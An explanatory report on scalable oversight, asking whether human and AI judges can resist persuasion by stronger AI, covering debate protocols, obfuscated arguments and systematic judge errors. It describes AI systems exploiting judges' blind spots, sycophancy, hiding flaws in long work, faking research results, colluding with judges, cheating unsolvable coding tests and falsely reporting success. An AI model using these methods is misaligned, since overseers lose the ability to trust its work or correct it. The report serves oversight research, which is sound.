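# Can human overseers, and AI overseers modelled on them, resist persuasion by more capable AI systems?

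## Overseers, persuasion and what it means to resist

Developers train AI systems, and check them before release, largely by having an overseer, or judge, decide whether to accept what a system has produced. The decision then serves as a reward in training or as evidence that the system is safe. Sometimes the overseer is a person or a group of people, but increasingly it is a model built to imitate or predict human judgment. The term "human-derived overseer" covers all of these.

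The arrangement works as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. This becomes difficult when there is a capability gap, meaning that the system is better at the task than its overseer. The overseer then cannot fully check the work and has to rely on the system's own explanation of it, so a system that explains well may win approval for a wrong answer. Approving wrong answers during training rewards them and makes them more common, and approving them in a safety review lets an unsafe system pass.

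### Where the verdicts enter

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often score an answer by comparing it with a known solution. Open-ended tasks can't be checked this way, so developers have turned to rubrics, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the grades are combined into a single score.

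For much of what people want from an assistant, the score is a judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets that judgment from people, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets it from an AI judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of a human. Developers use both. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the model's training methods.

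The same document shows how much a release decision can rest on human opinion. Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds below which it could easily rule out that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed it could fully take over such a role.

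Human judgment is weaker on some tasks than on others. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Recognising a bus in a photograph counts as fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes the answer right, but people do it well. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether (a supposed medium for light waves) until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. On such tasks, human approval does not show that an answer is correct. Physicists were able to correct their mistake through further experiments, but someone who wrongly approves a dangerous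 AI system may not get the chance to correct the error.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds work on it. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives an everyday example of the problem, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

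### Raters, experts, reward models and AI judges

Raters, usually paid workers who compare answers and pick the better one, are the most direct kind of human-derived overseer. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company still uses such workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Raters bring the flaws of human judgment to this work. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to several that psychologists have studied for decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of two answers people prefer, an initial number pulls later estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they have found something good enough.

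Panels of experts have knowledge that most raters lack, and they can take their time and argue among themselves. Because experts are scarce, they are better suited to audits and release decisions than to the enormous number of verdicts that training requires. They can verify harder work than most raters can, but there is still a point beyond which their verification fails. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris and colleagues, lists "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside limited attention.

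A reward model stands in for human raters. Developers record many human comparisons and fit the model to predict them, and it can then score every answer in a training run. The usual form gives each answer a score r and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The model learns the pattern of raters' past choices, both good and bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when such outputs make them less sceptical. A reward model fitted to these preferences would also reward fluency.

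An AI judge is influenced by people less, and less directly. Their influence comes through the human writing it learned from, the human feedback in its training, and any instructions or rubric it is given. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think developers will naturally use the previous generation of a model to judge the next. The verdict depends on the judge as well as the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and varied the judge, which meaningfully changed the trained model. Cost still pushes developers towards AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), write that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

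### Persuasion and its neighbours

Researchers disagree on what "persuasion" covers, and some reserve the word for appeals to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), use it as an umbrella term for any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues build on that framework in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The broad sense is more useful for oversight, where the belief being influenced is the overseer's verdict and the overseer may be a model.

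In Akbulut and colleagues' account, rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Their account leaves out coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices, and nudging, which changes how the choices are presented.

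Informing differs from all of these in its aim. Someone who informs a judge supplies whatever bears on the question, whichever answer it supports, while a persuader supplies what favours one answer. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, even the control group, who read information cards and never spoke to a model, saw a selection of information that made one option look better, and such a selection need not include any false statements.

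Even rational persuasion can lead an overseer to the wrong verdict. El-Sayed and colleagues note that it can do harm when the listener lacks access to important information, and an overseer judging a more capable AI is in roughly that position. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a less clear-cut case, in which the persuader offers false reasons and the listener reasons properly from them to a wrong conclusion.

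Many of these definitions also depend on intent, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that belief and intent are hard to ascribe to AI systems. This report can mostly set that difficulty aside, because training that rewards approval will favour whatever wins approval, whether or not the model has anything like an intent to mislead. The practical test is whether the overseer's verdict moved towards the truth or away from it.

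### Resisting without being stubborn

Experimenters mostly study resistance to persuasion in two set-ups. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer to a judge, who can usually ask it questions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and the judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran both. Their debaters were two copies of the same model, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Consultancy is closer to ordinary use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer has no second model arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the standard experimental version of consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

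Suppose a judge is right on 60% of questions before hearing anything, and a consultant then argues for the true answer half the time. A stubborn judge who never changes an answer stays at 60%, while a credulous judge who always adopts the consultant's answer falls to 50%.

A discerning judge switches to the right answer 80% of the time when it starts out wrong and hears a true argument, and to the wrong answer 20% of the time when it starts out right and hears a false one. An argument for what it already believes doesn't change its answer. When the consultant argues for the truth, the judge keeps the 60% of questions it already had right and gains 80% of the other 40%, so its accuracy is 92%. When the consultant argues for the false answer, the judge keeps only 80% of its original 60%, so its accuracy is 48%. The average is 70%.

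| Judge | Consultant argues for the truth half the time | Consultant always argues for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 60% | 60% |
| Credulous | 50% | 0% |
| Discerning | 70% | 48% |

In the first case, only the discerning judge gains from listening, and it gains because it yields to good arguments. The difference between its two conversion rates is an example of a truth advantage, which is how much more a judge is moved by someone arguing for a true claim than by someone arguing equally hard for a false one. In the second case, the same judge is just as discerning but does worse than the judge who ignored everything.

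More generally, let p be the judge's starting accuracy, q the share of arguments that favour the truth, a the rate at which true arguments correct the judge when it is wrong, and b the rate at which false arguments mislead it when it is right. Final accuracy is then p + q(1 − p)a − (1 − q)pb. With the numbers above, listening improves accuracy as long as the consultant argues for the truth more than about 27% of the time. With the same a and b, a judge who starts at 90% accuracy and hears a consultant who argues for the truth half the time ends at 85%, because it has many correct beliefs to lose and few errors to correct.

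Models can learn to resist good persuasion as well as bad. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared three ways of training language models, testing each on an equal mix of good and bad persuasion. Training only to resist helped against wrong answers but destroyed the models' ability to accept right ones, and their overall scores fell. Training only to accept generally had the opposite effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. How often a judge changes its mind is therefore a poor measure of its quality. To account for this, Carro and colleagues had about half of their judges start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, so that they could count movement in both directions.

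### Random and systematic error

The conversion rates in the example are averages, so they don't show whether the judge's mistakes are random. If they are, repetition helps. A judge that answers a question correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, will be right about 90% of the time if we take the majority answer from nine tries. A systematic error is a mistake the judge makes every time it meets a certain kind of input. Repetition doesn't remove these errors and can make the majority answer less accurate than a single try. If some style of argument reliably misleads the judge, so that it is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer from nine tries will be right about 10% of the time.

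Kenton and colleagues sampled their AI judge eight times per answer and averaged the votes, which reduces noise. Without an opposing critic, the model in training still learned to exploit the judge's remaining errors. This is called judge hacking, which means winning favourable verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A related problem is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, or giving way to their stated view, at the expense of accuracy. An overseen system may flatter its judge, and an AI judge may defer to whoever is arguing.

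A low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee a low error rate in debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, considers a human judge who errs on only a small fraction of the questions people normally receive. Debaters trained to win may steer towards an unusual set of questions, most of which the judge gets wrong. The judge would then be wrong most of the time, even though their ability had not declined.

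### Three views

One view is that debate favours the truth, because a liar facing an equally able opponent has to defend a false story, and pointing out the flaw is easier than hiding it. A second view is that a sufficiently capable system will find the judge's systematic errors in any format, because training rewards it for finding them. A third view is that the overseer can stay reliable if designers limit what reaches it, for example by restricting how much a system may say or by breaking a hard question into smaller ones that people judge well.

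All three could be true of some tasks and some judges, and much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a true argument moves real judges more than an equally skilful false one, and whether the difference persists as the arguer grows stronger. Another is how quickly training uncovers a judge's systematic errors, and whether an opponent exposes them or learns to use them as well. It also matters whether AI judges share human weaknesses or have others of their own, and whether restricting what an overseer sees keeps out more bad argument than good evidence.

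## The case that debate gives truth the advantage

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

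### Why lying should be harder

Irving and colleagues base their debate rules on the claim that an opponent needs to find only one flaw in a false story to beat a liar. A system can win by refuting one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. The systems aren't assigned sides either, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If the claim holds, a system that lies will lose to one that doesn't, and training both to win pushes both towards honesty.

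"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate follows one line of objection and reply until a side runs out of answers, without covering other considerations such as beaches or summer temperatures. The judge has to understand only the last point.

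The board game Go works similarly. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. The result of that one game is evidence about the opening move, because a strong opponent would have tried to exploit a bad one.

### What a limited judge can check

To show how much debate could expand the range of problems a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer. They replace the human with a program, H, which represents a judge who can do a modest amount of checking. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

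Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in P, the class that a polynomial-time program can solve. An adviser helps, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it took a long time to solve. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x that the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning from human approval, in which the system may find a solution that the person could not, but the person still has to recognise it as good.

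The answers to some questions seem to have no short proof. To prove that an opening move wins a game, for example, Alice would have to show that it works against every reply, and there are too many replies to list. In a debate, Alice instead chooses a move x, her opponent Bob chooses the most damaging reply y he can find, and the judge looks only at that pair. If Bob plays perfectly and still fails, no reply defeats x. The question now has the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that for question q there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge H rules for Alice.

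Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, far more. It also contains perfect play in Go with a capped number of turns and the simulation of a physical system for an exponential number of steps.

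The proof starts from a standard theorem that every PSPACE question has an equivalent statement in this alternating form. Alice picks the value for each "there is", and Bob picks the value for each "for every". If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. Perfect play therefore produces the right verdict, and the judge runs H only once, on the values the players chose.

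By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted adviser can have the same reach without Bob. But as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, that theorem fails when the calculation has to consult something nobody can look inside, such as human judgment, while the result for debate still holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two real systems will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. They show that a single adviser can still suffice for calculations that consult human judgment, provided that a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the final answer.

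### A small debate worked through

A scaled-down version of another example from Irving and colleagues shows how a debate reduces a large question to a step the judge can check. The question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The judge can add and test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all 64. The right answer is 18, and Alice says 19. She must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, with the two figures adding up to 19. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that half in turn, and they continue until one number is left.

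| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 0 | 1 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 |

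Alice can put her error wherever she likes, but she can't get rid of it, because her counts have to add up to a total that is one too high. After six splits she has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 18 and split the ranges honestly, her count for every half would have been correct, and Bob would have lost whichever one he disputed. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of about a trillion numbers needs 40 splits.

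The judge may not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a variant in which one debater writes down every intermediate result of a calculation and the other points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a calculation of s elementary steps, the judge needs to read only about log₂ s + 3 bits, which cover the pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

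The debaters in these results have unlimited computing power. This matters in the prime-counting example, where Bob could pick the false half each time only because he knew the true count for both halves.

### The pixel experiments

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. They trained it on random pixels, from which it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other committed to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not misreport. A search program with access to the judge chose the pixels, so both sides played well. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. When the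 judge saw only four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong one, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Random pixels are a weak baseline for debate, because any well-informed selection of pixels might have helped the judge as much. An improved version of the experiment, posted in 2026, compared debate with consultancy and gave both the same budget for searching through possible selections. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells. The consultant or lead debater could argue for any label, and the main measure was how often that AI chose to argue for the true label.

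With a judge trained only on random cells, consultants chose the true label less often as they searched harder. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, because they were finding rare selections that fooled the judge. Debaters' accuracy stayed roughly level, and with the most search it was 5 to 23 points higher than the consultants'. But debate was never more than about 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections. When the experimenters trained the judge on the selections that the agents made, debate's lead disappeared. On handwritten digits, where the judge could also see which label the agent was arguing for, consultancy and the best form of debate both reached about 94%.

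In this setting the opponent protected a naive judge from manipulation but did little for a judge who knew what kind of selection to expect. That protection still counts in debate's favour, because developers can't retrain people as freely as they can retrain a small network. Neither experiment tests the complexity argument well, because the judges lacked evidence, while the argument is about a judge who lacks the computing power to work through the evidence.

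### What the argument assumes

The complexity result applies to real overseers only if the judge is right about the last step. In the theorem this is true by definition, because whatever the judge, H, decides counts as correct, but people are less reliable. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people meet it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces a similar idea to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell.

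The honest side also has to be able to find the flaw in a false argument, as Bob did with the primes, and not just be sure that there is one.

Finally, training has to produce something close to optimal play. A theorem about perfect players doesn't show that ordinary training methods will find good strategies. Irving and colleagues point out that systems could, for example, learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty and then start losing to liars.

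### Obfuscated arguments

The main objection to debate is that debaters may be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They had already found fixes for several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words, they let the opponent question a separate copy of the debater, saved at the moment it made a statement. In theory, this technique, called cross-examination, extends debate beyond PSPACE to problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, without either knowing where the flaw was.

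They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors, but nobody has found them. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and no factor above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but to reliably tell which, an honest opponent would have to be able to factor the number. It is as if Bob, in the prime-counting debate, knew that 19 was wrong but couldn't count the primes in either half.

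Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that the opponent thinks is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. The opponent can't tell which and has to guess. The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in the same way, and after k rounds there are 2^k assertions, of which only one is false. After ten rounds, a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

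Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge may be unable to tell them from obfuscated ones. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, the other says there must be an error somewhere, and nearly every step anyone checks is fine. The RSA argument looks suspicious because factoring is known to be hard, and Barnes and Christiano did not expect it to fool a judge. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they believed they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

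Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally err. This removes most of the theoretical power that the second debater added. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) mentions a fallback in which judges rule only when one side has positively proved its case, but this also gives up some of debate's power.

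### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person rules on that step alone. This avoids obfuscation because Bob can check every step himself, so Alice can't hide a flaw from him. The paper proves that the honest side can win with only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments required doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

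People don't always agree, so the paper also covers human judgments that are matters of probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as flawed. She has to state what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her figure. This version requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to small changes in human opinion. If the probabilities of people's answers shift by up to δ, the probability of the final verdict can shift by at most K × δ, where K measures that sensitivity. The number of human judgments needed grows as K², so the method saves few of them once K approaches the square root of the number of steps.

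The protocol has two demanding requirements. The debaters must be able to predict human verdicts very accurately, and Alice must be able to produce an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the second requirement can fail because an AI system's own calculation may be short while a version that people could check is far too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens if people consistently answer some of the questions wrongly.

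### Making the accuser find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to narrowing the argument step by step but change who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the last round. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she got the direction right.

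Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, his error falls to about 1 point. She gains almost nothing, because she can't find the flaw in her own argument any better than he can.

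This works for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100.

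For an argument with d levels, they prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her expected payoff to roughly that figure multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she loses about a tenth of the payoff. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments, and an honest Alice may lose if her only argument is unstable, such as a long mathematical proof.

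The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get any particular one wrong. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is about two million times larger for ten subclaims than for three. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him would require the true answers, so training might not find him. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

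### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and runs it in an isolated datacentre. The argument has four main claims, the first of which concerns equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing its strategy.

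| Claim | Does it depend on the human judge? |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game. | Not directly. The main worry is that the agent deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards. |
| Close to equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. | Yes, directly. |
| The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent, because training continues. | Indirectly, since the continued training relies on the same judgments. |
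| The setting can tolerate that many errors. | Indirectly, since the agent might save its harmful actions for cases where the judging fails. |

The claim about wrong answers requires good judges, a debate protocol that can deal with obfuscated arguments, and questions that step-by-step argument can settle. Buhl and colleagues worry that such argument may not settle matters of research taste, which people learn from many examples and find hard to defend in steps.

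It also requires that people's systematic errors be small, and that the model standing in for them during training have small systematic errors too. To test the people, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where someone can check the answers, but they warn that good results there may not carry over to other questions. When they wrote, debate had improved judges' accuracy mainly in experiments where the debaters could see information hidden from the judge. The model that imitates people might also misrepresent their views on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging.

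Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. One improvement they propose is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

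## The case that a stronger system will find the judge's errors

Letting debaters block the questions that people get wrong would help only if somebody knew which questions those were. People who doubt that overseers can resist persuasion expect a capable system to find them first. Their argument has four premises:

1. A judge turns what it reads into a verdict in a fairly fixed way.
2. On some inputs, the judge gets the verdict wrong every time.
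3. Training, or a search through many drafts, keeps the outputs that win favourable verdicts.
4. More capable systems search better.

If all four hold, then as systems improve, the judge will be wrong about more and more of the outputs it approves.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a system trained on a weaker judge's scores to a student with a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are flawed. The judge's error is the score it gives minus the score the answer deserves. Training can raise the judge's score by improving the answers or by increasing this error. The post's main concern is a system that understands human mistakes well enough to predict the error, because it could then aim for the error directly.

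### A judge who is wrong 1% of the time

Suppose a system is defending a wrong answer, and the judge would reject 99% of the arguments it might make and accept the other 1%. If the system writes N independent arguments and submits the one most likely to win, the chance that at least one of them would work is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 63% for 100 arguments and 99% for 500, even though the judge's error rate on individual arguments is still 1%.

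To pick an argument that will win, the system has to predict how the judge will rule. It could test drafts on a copy of the judge, if the judge is a model, or rely on what it has learned from past verdicts. During training, it doesn't need to predict the ruling, because it tries many arguments and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds more common.

These figures assume that the drafts are independent, but drafts from one model tend to resemble each other, so a hundred of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. The figures also assume that the judge's errors are spread evenly across wrong answers. If the judge instead accepts 10% of the arguments for a tenth of wrong answers and none for the rest, the average is still 1%, but a hundred drafts succeed almost every time on that tenth and never on the rest, so the overall success rate is about 10%.

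A system that can produce right answers also has less need to exploit the judge's errors. If the judge accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often the system is right.

| Share of the system's answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0% | 100% |

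A system that gets better at a task has more right answers to offer, but if it also gets better at predicting the judge, it can get more of its wrong answers accepted. The risk is highest on tasks where a right answer is much harder to produce than one that looks right. Bowkis and colleagues cite an extreme case, coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on such tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They say many errors by current models are still relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks become harder to verify.

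### Where people's errors come from

AISI lists several sources of systematic error in human feedback, including prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. A system that seeks approval could also take advantage of each of the five bottlenecks that Voudouris and colleagues identify:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgment.** The system could win approval by changing how it presents an answer.
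- **Plural and contested values.** It could learn what a particular rater favours and supply that.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** It could leave a flaw deep inside a long piece of work.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** People find it hard to work out what would have happened if the system had acted differently, so a mediocre result may pass for a good one.
- **Expertise-limited verification.** It could make claims that the reviewer doesn't know enough to check.

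Voudouris and colleagues want cognitive scientists to help make human judgments reliable enough for overseeing AI. But they point out that AI systems aren't constrained in the same way by the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people. A human adviser who misleads a client, for example, may lose their reputation or their job.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes left after training on human feedback will mostly be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. Some may be mistakes that people would never make. For example, an AI agent testing whether another model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might give the test away by naming a file "scheming_test.py", and a reviewer might not think to check the file name. A second opinion from another AI system may not help much, because systems trained against the same reward model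 inherit its biases.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

In 2025 Hilton and Irving, both then at AISI, analysed how debaters might steer a judge towards questions that the judge gets wrong. They distinguished between two distributions, each describing how often different questions come up. The natural distribution covers the questions people normally meet, while the induced distribution covers those that reach the judge at the end of a debate, after the debaters have been trained to play well.

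If a judge gets 10,000 out of a million questions wrong, and all the questions are equally common in ordinary life, the judge's natural error rate is 1%. If debaters draw half of their final questions from those 10,000, the error rate in debates is at least 50%, and if they draw all of them from the 10,000, it is 100%.

The judge's natural error rate is informative about debates only if the mix of questions in debates stays close to the mix in ordinary life. If no question becomes more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary life, the error rate in debates can be at most k times the natural one. With a natural rate of 1%, a tenfold shift could raise it to 10%, and a hundredfold shift could raise it to 100%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know how common those questions are in ordinary life. They also need to estimate the judge's error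 rate. Irving suggests giving some of the questions to larger and more expert teams with more time, which works where extra effort produces more accurate answers.

Hilton and Irving propose a rule for a judge who errs on at most a fraction ε of natural questions, where nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the natural distribution and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

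The rule can also block true conclusions. If all the questions that bear on a specialised claim make up less than ε of what people normally ask, Bob can overrule every one of them, and Alice loses even if she is right. Irving suggests raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. He concedes that this isn't ideal, since it sets ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by what is safe.

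### Wei Dai on arguments that corrupt judgment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, argued in 2018 that human values probably share a weakness with machine-learning systems. An image classifier can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake, and on inputs unlike those it learned from. Dai sees no reason why human values should be different, and suspects that they make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less random answers outside it. Voudouris and colleagues likewise describe values as dependent on context and changing over time, and ask how interacting with AI systems will alter them.

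According to Dai, a system could do this damage while sincerely trying to help. While trying to work out what someone most wants, it might in effect search for adversarial examples to that person's values. If someone asks it for moral or philosophical arguments, it might give them ones that are "wrong but extremely persuasive".

Dai also thinks that manipulating people is easier than defending them against manipulation. An AI system can learn to manipulate relatively easily because it can measure success simply by checking whether the target has accepted the intended belief. A system that defends someone has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to do that. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would also lose the conversations that improve their moral views.

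In 2025 Dai raised a similar worry about AISI's safety case for debate. Human judges might face kinds of questions they had never considered, and either give confused answers or need a long time to think. In his view, people generally use philosophy to deal with unfamiliar questions, but it is slow, and people who accept a bad idea can be very hard to talk out of it. He points to philosophers who disagree strongly, are each confident of their own position and rarely change their minds. Philosophers can't test their ideas the way engineers can test a design by building it.

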